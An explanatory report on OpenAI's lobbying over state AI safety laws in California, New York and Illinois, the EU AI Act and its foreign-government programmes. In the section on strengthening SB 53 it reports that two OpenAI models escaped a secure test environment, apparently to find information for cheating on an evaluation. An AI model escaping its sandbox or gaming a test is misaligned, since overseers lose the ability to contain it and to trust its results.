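The national security argument was the best of these, because testing a model's knowledge of weapons can require classified information. But the federal system that Kwon preferred hardly existed. He pointed to voluntary commitments, an executive order and a few bills that OpenAI had endorsed, including the one to make the AI Safety Institute permanent. None of them would have imposed a duty of care on developers.

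Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill" (Silicon Republic, *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation*, 2024). He was mostly right. Kwon mentioned the bill's safety protocols and its new state board, but he objected to a state being in charge of them and asked for no amendments. The same objection would have applied to any state law on catastrophic risk, including the three OpenAI now supports.

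Besides writing letters, OpenAI reportedly put plans for more office space in San Francisco on hold while it pressed Newsom to veto the bill, Lapowsky notes. OpenAI declined to comment on this. Some of its employees publicly supported the bill.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 that September, as OpenAI wanted, but his stated reason was different. He objected that the bill would apply strict standards based on a model's size without adequately considering whether the model was used in a high-risk setting, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). OpenAI had argued that states should leave the subject to Washington, but that same month Newsom convened a group of experts to advise California on frontier models, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener.

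### SB 53 and the request for a substitute

In 2025 Wiener introduced a new bill, SB 53, which his office presented as writing into law the safety commitments that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had made voluntarily. The bill would make developers publish their methods and report their failures, but California would not judge whether they had been careful enough.

*OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) sets out the main duties, which apply to AI developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue. Each developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to make weapons, carrying out serious cyberattacks or evading human control. It must also describe how it protects its models from theft. If a loss of control or unauthorised access leads to injury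 or damage, the developer generally has 15 days to tell the state, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The law also protects whistleblowers, lets the attorney general seek civil penalties and creates CalCompute, a public computing consortium for research. California must review the law every year, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

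OpenAI made its request on 11 August 2025, seven weeks before the signing. Lehane (2025) wrote to Newsom rather than to Wiener, and he did not name SB 53 or say whether OpenAI supported it. He asked California to consider a developer compliant with state requirements once it had done either of two things:

- signed a parallel framework such as the EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments linked to the European AI Act
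- entered into a safety agreement with a relevant federal agency, such as CAISI

OpenAI had just announced that it would sign the European code and was already working with CAISI, so it would have qualified immediately.

Lehane's reasons were partly practical. He thought a company should not have to prove the same thing to three governments, and that CAISI, unlike a state, could run tests that need sensitive information. Taken literally, though, his proposal would have treated a company as compliant once it signed, even if it then broke its promises. European regulators could enforce their own law, but an agreement with CAISI was voluntary, and California could not have punished a company that ignored one.

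He also asked Newsom to exempt small developers and warned against a "CEQA for AI innovation". CEQA is California's 1970 environmental review law, which OpenAI (2025), in its public summary of the letter, blamed for making it much harder to build housing. Lehane ended the letter by saying that if California took this path, OpenAI would consider being the first company to sign up to a "California Approach". A year earlier, Kwon had told a senator that California should not regulate frontier safety at all. Lehane was now offering the governor a way to regulate it that would require very little of OpenAI.

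Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025. *California governor signs landmark AI safety law* (Nolan, 2025) emphasised the law's disclosure duties and whistleblower protections. A developer that has signed the European code must still publish a framework under the California law, so OpenAI did not get the general substitute it had asked for. It did get a law without mandatory audits. Advocates had wanted them in California and New York, but neither state kept them, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Lehane's letter does not mention audits, so it is not evidence that OpenAI had them removed.

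OpenAI later described its role in SB 53 generously. Lehane said the company had "worked to improve SB 53". Nathan Calvin, the general counsel of Encode, an AI safety group that supported the bill, wrote that he laughed out loud when he read this. In September 2026 Lehane listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", while Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that the company lobbied against it. The August letter does not quite fit either description, because OpenAI wanted a way around most of the bill's requirements but, unlike with SB 1047, did not ask Newsom for a veto.

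### Hochul's rewrite of the RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in 2025, with Assembly member Alex Bores as its lead sponsor. The bill originally contained an audit requirement similar to the one Illinois later adopted. That requirement was "quietly stripped after months of negotiations featuring heavy industry influence", according to *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights.

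The negotiations took place with Governor Kathy Hochul. In New York, a governor can sign a bill on the understanding that the legislature will soon pass agreed changes to it, so the governor's staff and the bill's sponsors can negotiate much of the final text after the public votes. Lapowsky reports that Hochul dramatically rewrote the RAISE Act to make it substantially similar to SB 53. She signed it in December.

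A company that already complies with SB 53 has only a little more to do in New York. New York requires large developers to register certain information with the state, name people the state can contact and help pay for the system, as Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains. But New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

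Lehane praised Hochul for "harmonizing" New York's law with California's. No letter from OpenAI to Hochul seems to be public, so it is unclear which changes the company requested. Calvin says that OpenAI weakened the law, mainly by pressing the governor to align it with California's.

The RAISE Act is the critics' strongest example. The New York legislature had agreed to a stronger bill, Governor Hochul removed the stronger provisions, and the result was what OpenAI wanted. Lehane later told Politico that he and his colleagues had particular success in shaping the California and New York laws through the governors. But other companies also took part in those talks, and Hochul may have had her own reasons to prefer a law that California had already adopted.

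### Illinois, from a liability shield to audits

In early 2026, OpenAI supported a much weaker Illinois bill than the one it later endorsed. Senator Bill Cunningham, a Democrat, introduced the weaker bill, SB 3444, in February, according to PPC Land, and OpenAI testified for it. The company's support became widely known in April.

According to Munis (2026), in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, the Illinois bill would shield a frontier developer from liability for a catastrophe that killed or seriously injured 100 or more people, or that caused more than $1 billion in property damage. The developer would be protected even if its model had helped someone make a biological or nuclear weapon. It would lose the protection if it had caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, or if it had not published its safety and transparency reports. According to Tolomia (2026), in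 *OpenAI is backing a state bill to shield AI companies from lawsuits*, the shield would also lapse if Congress passed overlapping rules.

This was close to the opposite of SB 1047, under whose reasonable care standard a merely careless developer could have been liable. SB 3444 would have protected that developer from liability, because carelessness falls short of recklessness, which means knowing about a serious risk and disregarding it. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Munis that the bill set the bar "very low" and that intent would be very hard to prove. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University who has worked on stricter liability bills, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because developers would get near-total protection in exchange for a weak duty to publish.

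OpenAI's spokesperson defended SB 3444 as reducing the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses have the technology. Published safety plans might help, but the bill contained no means of enforcing them, and the company did not explain how removing the threat of lawsuits would make developers more careful. Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It supported SB 3261, which would have required public plans for safety and child protection, set up incident reporting and made developers liable when a model seriously harmed a child.

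OpenAI was still backing a very broad liability shield in April 2026, less than two months before it ruled out blanket protection in its federal blueprint.

OpenAI endorsed SB 315, an Illinois AI safety bill, in May. MultiState, which tracks state legislation, called this a "sudden change of heart" by a key voice in the debate. Both chambers passed the bill by large margins at the end of the month, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). NYU researchers describe fierce opposition from the tech lobby, but not from OpenAI or Anthropic.

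SB 315 covers the same large developers as SB 53 and has nearly the same definitions. Its registration and fee system comes from New York. Illinois added more detailed whistleblower protections, which require a large developer to have an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to an employee who makes a report, and give its directors a quarterly summary.

The main addition is a yearly independent audit. Davis Wright Tremaine notes that this duty starts on 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies if that is later. Most of the other provisions take effect a year earlier. The law sets rules on the auditor's competence and conflicts of interest, and on publication of the report.

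An auditor under SB 315 checks whether the company has followed its own safety framework. This is a real improvement on asking the public to trust the company's account, since the auditor should catch a developer that promises a test and then skips it. But a developer with an undemanding framework could still pass. O'Leary, OpenAI's vice president of global policy, praised the law in an op-ed for "real accountability", with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Those fines are small for a company of OpenAI's size, which in early 2026 took in $3 million of revenue in a little over an hour.

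Only the attorney general can enforce the Illinois law, as in California and New York. This may explain why OpenAI could accept audits in 2026 but not SB 1047 in 2024, even though audits with the same starting year were discussed both times. SB 1047 would also have let a court decide whether a developer had been careful enough, which none of the three laws that passed does.

### Reverse federalism step by step

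In an interview for Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*, published in May 2026, Lehane said the strategy behind the Illinois endorsement is to get big states to "mirror each other to de facto create a national standard".

OpenAI starts with the largest states. According to Dougherty (2026), Illinois lawmakers estimate that their state, California and New York make up about 40% of the US AI market. A developer can't easily leave a market of that size, and it would gain little by writing a different safety framework for other states, so the rules of these three can determine what it does nationwide. Lehane also chose states that were going to act anyway. He told Politico that regulation would happen in these "deep blue" states and the question was "what kind".

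The staff then concentrate on governors, whose offices Lehane described as the place "where the proverbial buck stops". A governor alone can veto a bill or ask for changes as a condition of signing it, while a legislature has many members and committees. Governors also answer for the whole state's economy. Lehane said Newsom and Hochul were particularly sensitive to the risk that their states would miss out on some of the gains from AI if a law were too strict.

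The company then asks each state to copy what the others have done. In his July 2026 essay, Lehane wrote that every law should require a published safety framework with risk assessments, reports of serious incidents, and independent audits. He acknowledged that legislators often add other provisions to win votes, but warned that too many would amount to "policy creep". He said this would create a patchwork of laws that regulators would struggle to enforce and that would take money away from safety, especially at small companies. He was scornful of states that might take a different approach, writing that a "performative or virtue signaling approach" would not work.

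The last step is to ask Congress to turn the shared text into federal law. Lehane argued that this should be easier once several large states agree on it. Under OpenAI's federal blueprint, the law would also preempt state rules on the same risks. That would change little for a company already following the shared text, but it would prevent other states from imposing stricter rules.

Lehane's model for lobbying the states is the tech industry's earlier campaign on data privacy. Congress never passed a general privacy law, so tech lobbyists worked to get nearly identical laws through one state legislature after another. Politico notes that privacy advocates widely regarded these laws as gifts to the industry, particularly because people could not sue over violations. The frontier safety laws don't let people sue over violations either. Lehane told Politico that this time OpenAI wants relatively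 strong rules, because government oversight gives the public confidence in AI.

The privacy example supports only part of his plan. The industry spread one text through the states, but Congress has still not adopted it. If AI follows the same course, OpenAI will have matching laws in some states but no protection from any state that passes a stricter law.

Republican states are another difficulty. Politico doubted that Lehane, a lifelong Democratic operative, would have much influence with Republican governors, and OpenAI has since hired a Republican to cover the Southeast. Lehane suggested that laws in those states might focus more on children's safety. He pointed out that OpenAI had endorsed the Kids Online Safety Act, a federal bill from Senator Marsha Blackburn, who was running for governor of Tennessee. Such laws would differ from SB 53, however, so winning over Republican states might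 mean giving up some of the uniformity the strategy is meant to produce.

Stan (2026), in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue*, noted that OpenAI was asking states for laws while a super PAC funded partly by its president was spending heavily to have Washington override them. Stan explained this apparent contradiction by arguing that OpenAI cares less about which government makes the rules than about "who holds the pen". The two campaigns are at least compatible, since reverse federalism also ends with a federal law. OpenAI tells state legislators that it welcomes state action, but it hopes to make that action temporary.

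### The request to strengthen SB 53

On 21 August 2026, OpenAI's global affairs team wrote on LinkedIn that California should make SB 53 stricter. It called the law an "important foundation" (Engadget, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*) but asked the state to require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for serious incidents, such as a model breaking into another organisation's systems, and to have stronger cybersecurity throughout development. OpenAI also wanted companies to send prompt written notice to anyone whose systems a model had broken into, and Lehane repeated this request for federal law in September.

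The requested changes closely match a failure at OpenAI. In the July breach of Hugging Face, two OpenAI models escaped a secure test environment, apparently looking for information that would let them cheat on an evaluation. SB 53 mostly deals with what developers disclose and report, whereas the changes would have required a company to look for this kind of behaviour while it was still building the model.

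Darren Kimura, chief executive of the AI control company AI Squared, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could become a "moat" around established companies, because smaller developers would struggle to pay for the required staff and technology. OpenAI admitted that its own new safeguards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". In August 2025, it had argued for fewer state requirements, citing the same concern about small companies.

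The moat argument is weakened by the fact that SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with at least $500 million in revenue. A start-up would be affected only if California later lowered that threshold. OpenAI would instead gain an advantage over other large developers that had not yet built similar monitoring, and if those companies were running powerful models without it, the public would have good reason to want the rule. Kimura accepted that the changes might both help OpenAI and be necessary.

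A month of bad publicity gave OpenAI another reason to be seen asking for rules, but the proposal was specific and would have legally required something the company was doing voluntarily.

### The four bills of September 2026

On 9 September, OpenAI endorsed four more California bills, all of which had already passed the legislature. Lehane wrote that OpenAI had not endorsed some of them in the past and had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. He did not say which ones, or whether the company had opposed any of them. None of the four bills added OpenAI's August requests to SB 53.

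| Bill | What it does | Newsom's decision |
|---|---|---|
| SB 813 | Sets criteria for designating independent organisations to assess AI risks | Signed it on 9 September |
| AB 1405 | Creates a state register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029 and bars unregistered people from covered audits | Signed it on 9 September |
| SB 1119 | Requires age checks, risk assessments, audits and parental controls for companion chatbots | Signed it on 10 September |
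| AB 1864 | Requires gene-synthesis companies to follow federal screening standards | Signed it on 30 September |

Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on the day OpenAI announced its support. The endorsement came too late to affect the text of either bill and is very unlikely to have affected his decision. In *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, Senator Jerry McNerney's office presented SB 813 as California taking the lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to.

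Under both laws, a covered audit assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law. The laws set up a system for auditors but do not appear to require a frontier developer to hire one. The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed the laws because California would have its own auditing regime while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI had made much the same argument against SB 1047. It now said that California could help set rules for assessors until Congress acted.

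SB 1119, also called Adam's Law, probably places the heaviest requirements on OpenAI. Chatbot operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). The bill was part of a child safety group that included limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, 2026). OpenAI had supported the bill earlier than the other three. It wrote to Newsom on 28 August that it "strongly supports" the bill, which it said built on measures already in its products (OpenAI, 2026).

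AB 1864 costs OpenAI nothing directly. It applies to companies that make synthetic DNA and the machines that produce it, because someone who used an AI model to design a dangerous virus would still need the genetic material. These companies must follow the September 2024 revision of the federal screening framework and publicly attest that they do. Violations carry a penalty of up to $5,000 a day, according to CalMatters' *AB 1864* (2026). Newsom signed the bill three weeks after the others, as part of a package described in the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

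The endorsements show a change in attitude more than they show influence. In July, Lehane warned states about "policy creep", but by September he wrote that "harmonization does not mean freezing requirements in place". He also said OpenAI supported the independent audits in a Massachusetts bill, so audits were becoming part of the text that OpenAI wanted states to copy.

### The dispute over whether OpenAI weakened the laws

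Calvin told Politico that OpenAI consistently worked to weaken SB 1047 and SB 53, and then watered down the RAISE Act. He is an opponent of the company, which subpoenaed him in 2025, but he took part in these fights and knows the bills well. His view of Illinois is more credible because it goes against his general criticism of OpenAI. He had expected the company to push for a law without audits and was pleasantly surprised when it did not. He thought its earlier approach looked "extremely reactive and haphazard", but its approach in Illinois was more like "a deliberate reset", perhaps because the company had realised that some of its tactics were failing.

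The timing fits his explanation, since OpenAI endorsed SB 315 only weeks after lawyers and Anthropic attacked the liability shield. The Hugging Face hack happened in July, too late to have caused the endorsement, but it probably explains the August request on SB 53.

OpenAI argues that matching rules make safety easier to enforce, and the argument has some merit. If three attorneys general use the same definition of a serious incident, they can compare reports, and a company has less room to argue about what it must disclose. But uniformity does not determine how strict the shared rule should be. California could have added audits to match New York, but New York dropped them instead. OpenAI also supported an Illinois law that was stronger than the other two, and the difference did not make the system unworkable.

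Newsom's office denies that OpenAI had special influence. His spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, told Politico that his decisions "are not engineered by any one stakeholder" and that nobody has "an outsized seat at this table". Hochul's spokespeople did not respond. Lehane has reason to overstate OpenAI's influence, since lobbyists benefit from a reputation for getting results, and Gallegos has reason to understate it, since a governor does not want to appear controlled by a company. Journalists have tended to side with Lehane. Politico wrote that the California and New York laws followed "substantial input from OpenAI lobbyists", and Curi wrote that the company had successfully influenced both.

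OpenAI was also only one of many companies lobbying in California. Tech companies spent about $40 million on lobbying there in 2025, according to an estimate cited in Gizmodo's *OpenAI Wants to Rewrite Its Washington Playbook With ‘Reverse Federalism’ Strategy*. OpenAI's fees to its outside firm in the state were less than 0.5% of that total. Those fees don't account for the salaries of OpenAI's own staff or Lehane's friendship with the governor, but other companies with the same preferences could easily have been responsible for a weaker bill.

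Drafts and amendments can settle some of this. They show what a bill once contained, when a provision disappeared and what replaced it. On audits, they support Calvin's claim that the New York law became weaker. They cannot show who asked for the change, so a reader also needs a dated request from the company, and the public evidence is uneven:

- **SB 1047.** OpenAI's letter is public and Newsom did veto the bill, but he gave a different reason.
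- **SB 53.** OpenAI's letter is public and makes a precise request, and the final law did not adopt it as a general rule.
- **RAISE Act.** The final law matches OpenAI's preferences, but its request to Hochul is not public.
- **SB 315.** OpenAI publicly endorsed the bill with its audit requirement, and that requirement became law.

The strongest claim of weakening therefore concerns the RAISE Act, the law with the least documentation of what OpenAI asked for. This is partly because legislators debate and amend bills in public, while a governor's staff can negotiate in meetings and phone calls that leave no trace in the bill's text. We would learn more about OpenAI's part in the act from emails and marked-up drafts from Hochul's office than from comparing its versions further.

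## Work on governments outside the United States

Some types of records that are missing in New York are public for the European Union's AI Act. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a TIME article, drew on documents about meetings and a position paper from 2022 and early 2023, which the European Commission released under freedom of information rules. OpenAI had only three people in global affairs at the start of 2023, and Lehane joined in 2024.

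### Lobbying on the AI Act

The AI Act places its strictest requirements on "high risk" AI, which must meet rules on transparency, traceability and human oversight. General-purpose models were hard to classify this way because the same model can write a birthday poem or sort job applications. Microsoft and Google argued that the strictest duties should fall on the company that uses a model for a risky purpose rather than the company that builds it, and OpenAI took a largely similar position.

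In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in Brussels for the first time. According to the Commission's record, they were concerned that the AI Act would class general-purpose systems as high risk. A Commission source told Perrigo that OpenAI "did not tell us what good regulation should look like". In September the company sent a seven-page white paper with more specific requests. OpenAI argued in it that GPT-3, the precursor to ChatGPT, was not high risk by itself, but conceded that people could use it in high-risk ways.

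| Request in the 2022 white paper | Text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 |
|---|---|
| Do not treat all general-purpose systems as high risk by default | No wording that calls them inherently high risk; a shorter list of duties for "foundation models" |
| Drop an amendment making generative AI high risk if people could mistake its output for authentic human work | No such amendment |
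| Exempt minor uses in education and employment, such as drafting exam questions or job descriptions | An exemption for systems that merely assist human decisions |

In the white paper, OpenAI also asked that developers be allowed to update a system quickly for safety reasons without first undergoing a long official assessment. Parliament still had to negotiate its text with national governments, and the law the EU adopted in 2024 kept separate duties for general-purpose models.

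Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, who read OpenAI's white paper at TIME's request, said, "They got what they asked for." The evidence of OpenAI's influence is better here than for any of the American state laws, because its request is dated and specific and the later text matches it. But Microsoft and Google wanted much the same on the main point, so the match does not prove that OpenAI's paper was decisive. Some of the requests were also sensible, since a tool that drafts exam questions for a teacher to check hardly needs the same controls as one that grades the exam.

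OpenAI told Perrigo that EU policymakers had asked for the overview. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, another digital rights group, summed up the paper as "trust us to self-regulate". He complained that OpenAI boasts about its safety measures but refuses when lawmakers propose to make them a legal minimum.

In May 2023, the same month he proposed AI licences to the US Senate, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act. He soon took this back and said the company had no plans to leave.

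The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Altman wanted licences only for models above some threshold of capability, and OpenAI could sincerely have believed that GPT-3 fell well below it. A company spokesperson told Perrigo that OpenAI had supported the separate category for foundation models. Still, it was much easier for the company to support an American licensing agency, which was only an idea, than the AI Act, which was close to becoming law and would cover products OpenAI was already selling.

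Two years before Lehane took over policy, a very small staff at OpenAI was already trying to lighten the most important AI law then under discussion. This episode counts against the view that political professionals turned the company against regulation.

### Policy staff in other countries

By June 2024 OpenAI had global affairs staff in seven countries outside the US, which *Computing* describes as places where discussion of AI policy is advanced. The company's first employee in India was a head of public policy, according to *OpenAI makes first India hire* (Phartiyal, 2024).

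OpenAI had already registered to lobby in Germany, which was not one of the seven. The Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2024), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register, names one person, Sandro Gianella, then head of policy and partnerships for Europe and the Middle East. By August 2026 the entry named six people, according to the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). The figures for 2024 in the table below come from the Bundestag's *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2025).

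| Year | Declared spending on lobbying in Germany | Staff time, in full-time posts |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Up to €10,000 | 0.10 |
| 2024 | €10,001 to €20,000 | 0.20 |
| 2025 | €180,001 to €190,000 | 0.25 |

OpenAI's spending in Germany rose at least ninefold in 2025, but staff time barely changed, so most of the new money probably went to outside help. Its entries support this. In 2024 OpenAI said that only it represented its interests, and in 2026 it added that it also commissions others. The German total for 2025 was still less than a tenth of the company's US federal lobbying spending that year.

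The six people named in Germany together account for only a quarter of one job, and at least two of them work across Europe. Martin Signoux and Julie Lavet also represented OpenAI in Ireland, where the company has its European headquarters. They met officials from the Department of Enterprise in the autumn of 2024, partly to learn how Ireland would enforce the AI Act, according to documents reported by The Currency (2025). The first contact was at a dinner during an AI industry event in Galway, and a formal meeting followed in October, a few weeks before the Irish elections.

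The EU's lobbying register is a weaker source than Germany's because companies declare their own budgets and the register is not legally binding. *The EU’s 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026), a report by LobbyControl, which campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, found at least 16 implausibly high figures among 189 corporate entries of €1 million or more. LobbyControl also suspects some large lobby groups of declaring too little. Meta has the largest declared budget of the tech companies, at more than €10 million a year. Agence Europe names OpenAI, Anthropic and the French company Mistral as recent arrivals in Brussels that are adding to total lobbying spending.

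### OpenAI for Countries

OpenAI's most ambitious work with foreign governments is OpenAI for Countries, a programme that it presents as global affairs work but that also sells its products. OpenAI announced the programme on 7 May 2025 as part of Stargate, its data centre project (OpenAI, 2025). Lehane said the programme grew out of the AI summit in Paris earlier that year, where several countries had asked for their own version of Stargate, according to The Decoder.

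In the launch announcement, OpenAI offered to help a partner country build data centres within its borders, which would keep sensitive data under that country's control. OpenAI would also provide a version of ChatGPT adapted to the local language and culture, for uses such as health and education, and invest in a national start-up fund alongside local investors. In return, the country would invest in expanding Stargate worldwide, and so in "continued US-led AI leadership". OpenAI promised to coordinate this work with the US government and set a first target of ten projects.

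Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told a panel that month that countries without the money for huge data centres could take part. "We'll provide the engine, and they're going to be providing the steering," he said, according to Fortune (2025).

OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) reports that 11 countries had partnerships with the company by January 2026. The table lists nine of them, plus Malta, which joined later.

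| Country | Main content of the partnership |
|---|---|
| United Arab Emirates | A data centre in Abu Dhabi, and Emirati investment in American Stargate sites |
| Norway | A data centre running on hydropower |
| Argentina | New data centre capacity; help with modernising public services |
| Australia | An A$7 billion computing campus built by the company NEXTDC; AI training for workers and small businesses |
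| Germany | AI tools for government agencies through the software company SAP |
| Estonia | ChatGPT Edu in every secondary school |
| Greece | AI in schools, teacher training and a start-up programme |
| Ireland | Training for small businesses and founders |
| Italy | Support for start-ups through a public investment fund |
| Malta | ChatGPT Plus for citizens, tied to an AI course |

The commitments in the eleven countries differ greatly. In some, OpenAI's main partner is a company rather than the state, and several of the deals are closer to a large software licence with training attached than to a government buying a Stargate project.

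The first partner also fits poorly with the programme's stated purpose. OpenAI defined "democratic AI" as including "the prevention of government use of AI to amass control", then signed the programme's first deal in the United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* stresses coordination with the US government. In practice, "democratic" seems to mean aligned with the US and not with China. Washington shares that foreign policy aim, but it is different from OpenAI's definition.

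Axios' *OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI* (2025) noted that OpenAI has to expand abroad for its enormous investments to pay off, and that it presents the same expansion as a way to counter Chinese influence.

*Ending the Capability Overhang* is a good example of how the two purposes mix. A "capability overhang" is the gap between what AI tools can do and how people typically use them. OpenAI compared countries by how many reasoning tokens (the text a model generates while working through a problem) its models produced per user. It found that leading countries used three times as many per person as lagging ones, and advised governments to close the gap. The idea is plausible, since economies gain from new technology only when people use it well. But the measure covers only subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, which costs $20 a month, and OpenAI admits that this introduces some selection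 bias. It also counts only use of OpenAI's product, so a country whose workers had switched to a competitor would appear to be falling behind.

Ireland's public lobbying register, Lobbying.ie, shows the overlap between OpenAI's sales and lobbying. The company's partnership in Ireland runs through Dogpatch Labs, a start-up centre in Dublin. In its return to the register, OpenAI's listed lobbying activities included a minister's attendance at its small business event at Dogpatch Labs and a visit to its San Francisco headquarters led by the deputy prime minister, Simon Harris.

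Governments may gain a good deal from such partnerships. OpenAI says more than 60% of teachers in Estonia use ChatGPT Edu every week. A small country could not build an equivalent. The risk is that governments become dependent on the company. Six of the ten countries in the table belong to the EU, whose member governments help enforce the AI Act and vote on changes to it. A minister whose schools rely on ChatGPT has a reason to avoid a dispute with OpenAI. None of the published terms link a deal to a government's position on regulation, but the incentive exists without such a link.

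### George Osborne's appointment

OpenAI announced in December 2025 that George Osborne would run the programme from London as managing director, starting in January. Osborne, a Conservative, was Britain's chancellor of the exchequer from 2010 to 2016. He wrote on X that he believed OpenAI was the most exciting and promising company in the world, according to Capital Business' *Former UK chancellor George Osborne joins OpenAI* (2025). By late January he and Lehane were pitching the programme to officials at the World Economic Forum in Davos, RTÉ reported.

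The Information found Osborne's title a little vague. It compared him with Nick Clegg, the former deputy prime minister whom Facebook hired in 2018 to deal with governments, but judged Osborne's job to be much bigger. Lehane had described the job as working with governments on computing capacity, worker training, public services, and safety and cybersecurity standards.

That last duty is the most questionable part of the job, because the person who sells a government its AI systems will also advise it on the standards those systems should meet. Some of this advice is useful, since a technical supplier often knows more about the risks than the ministry does, but a government would be wise to get a second opinion from someone with nothing to sell.

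The revolving-door objection to OpenAI's American hires applies only partly to Osborne. He had left the Treasury more than nine years before OpenAI hired him, so he could hardly have shaped policy there with this job in mind. But as a former finance minister of a large country, he can get meetings with current finance ministers that a product manager could not, and smaller competitors would struggle to hire someone similar.

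### What OpenAI wants from Europe

OpenAI's approach to European rules has become less defensive since 2022. In the summer of 2025 it said it would sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Lehane tried to use that decision to support the company's case in California in his August letter to Governor Newsom.

In Germany, OpenAI's declared lobbying aims are a German AI safety institute, as a counterpart to CAISI in the US, and "competitive" implementation of the AI Act. European businesses usually use "competitive" to mean lighter rules.

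OpenAI wants Europe to do more on competition law. On 24 September 2025 it told the office of Teresa Ribera, the EU's antitrust chief, about its "difficulties" in competing with entrenched companies, and urged regulators to stop large platforms from locking in their customers. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Warns EU Antitrust Watchdogs of Big Tech’s Data Dominance* (2025) reports that OpenAI's concerns covered Google, Apple and Microsoft, one of OpenAI's largest investors. OpenAI leads the chatbot market but depends on other companies' clouds and app stores, and it asks for intervention where it is weaker.

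OpenAI has also offered European officials early access to its technology. In May 2026 a European Commission spokesperson said the company was "proactively offering" access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model for finding software vulnerabilities (Chiou, 2026, *European Commission in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic about access to AI models*). The offer resembles Altman's 2023 demonstrations of ChatGPT in Congress, though a tool that helps defend public networks is more useful to officials than a demonstration.

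In September 2026, Lehane asked Congress for independent assessment, incident reporting and evaluation before deployment. The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* noted the irony that the EU's AI Act already broadly requires these measures, and that the EU had just agreed to scale the Act back.

OpenAI has been fairly consistent about which AI systems strict rules should cover. In 2022 it opposed such rules for general-purpose products as a class, and by 2023 it supported a separate category for powerful models in Europe and a capability threshold in the US. In a 2026 essay, Lehane again limited the main duties to "the handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable systems. OpenAI has changed how much regulation it is willing to accept for those systems.

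### The proposal for an international forum

On 13 May 2026, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing, Lehane told reporters that OpenAI would support a global AI body led by the US and including China. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that he named the International Atomic Energy Agency as a possible model. He said one way to start would be to connect CAISI with other countries' AI safety institutes. A German institute of the kind OpenAI lobbies for would fit into that network. White House officials had earlier indicated they would reject worldwide governance of AI.

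Altman took the idea to the G7 summit in France on 17 June, where he was the first chief executive to speak at a lunch with heads of government. Lehane afterwards described a narrower forum than he had in May. Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026) quotes him on a forum for "the different democratic countries", which would leave China out. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he used to chair. G20 leaders created that board after the 2008 financial crisis, and it issues standards but cannot force its members to adopt them.

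In a 1 July article for the *Financial Times*, Altman proposed that the forum set standards, provide impartial analysis of AI's capabilities and risks, and make the technology available to countries and companies that follow the rules. He thought it could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs" and guard against unsafe racing. SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman calls for US-led international forum to set global AI standards* (2026) notes that he again cited the IAEA, along with aviation safety and financial standards, so it is unclear whether OpenAI still wanted China to join.

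The proposal is persuasive because it addresses access to AI. Days before the summit, the Trump administration had cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced models, and other governments learned that they could suddenly lose the best American AI. Lehane hoped that common standards would help secure "ongoing and continued access". That would protect both those governments and OpenAI for Countries, because few ministers will build public services on a model that the US government might withdraw.

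Enforcement is the weak point because outsiders can barely see into the data centres where labs train frontier models, whereas inspectors can visit an enrichment plant or examine an aircraft. SiliconANGLE cites Brookings Institution analysts who thought the G7 should accept the industry's help with standards only if the result was enforceable.

Altman's essay of May 2023 had already called for a body like the IAEA, so the proposal did not originate with OpenAI's new political staff. The staff took the idea to presidents and prime ministers and tied it to the company's domestic plans. In July 2026 Lehane called national legislation "critical" for a US-led framework. Congress has not passed any, so the US would be asking other countries to accept standards that its own federal law does not impose.

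## Election money, ballot measures and legal pressure on critics

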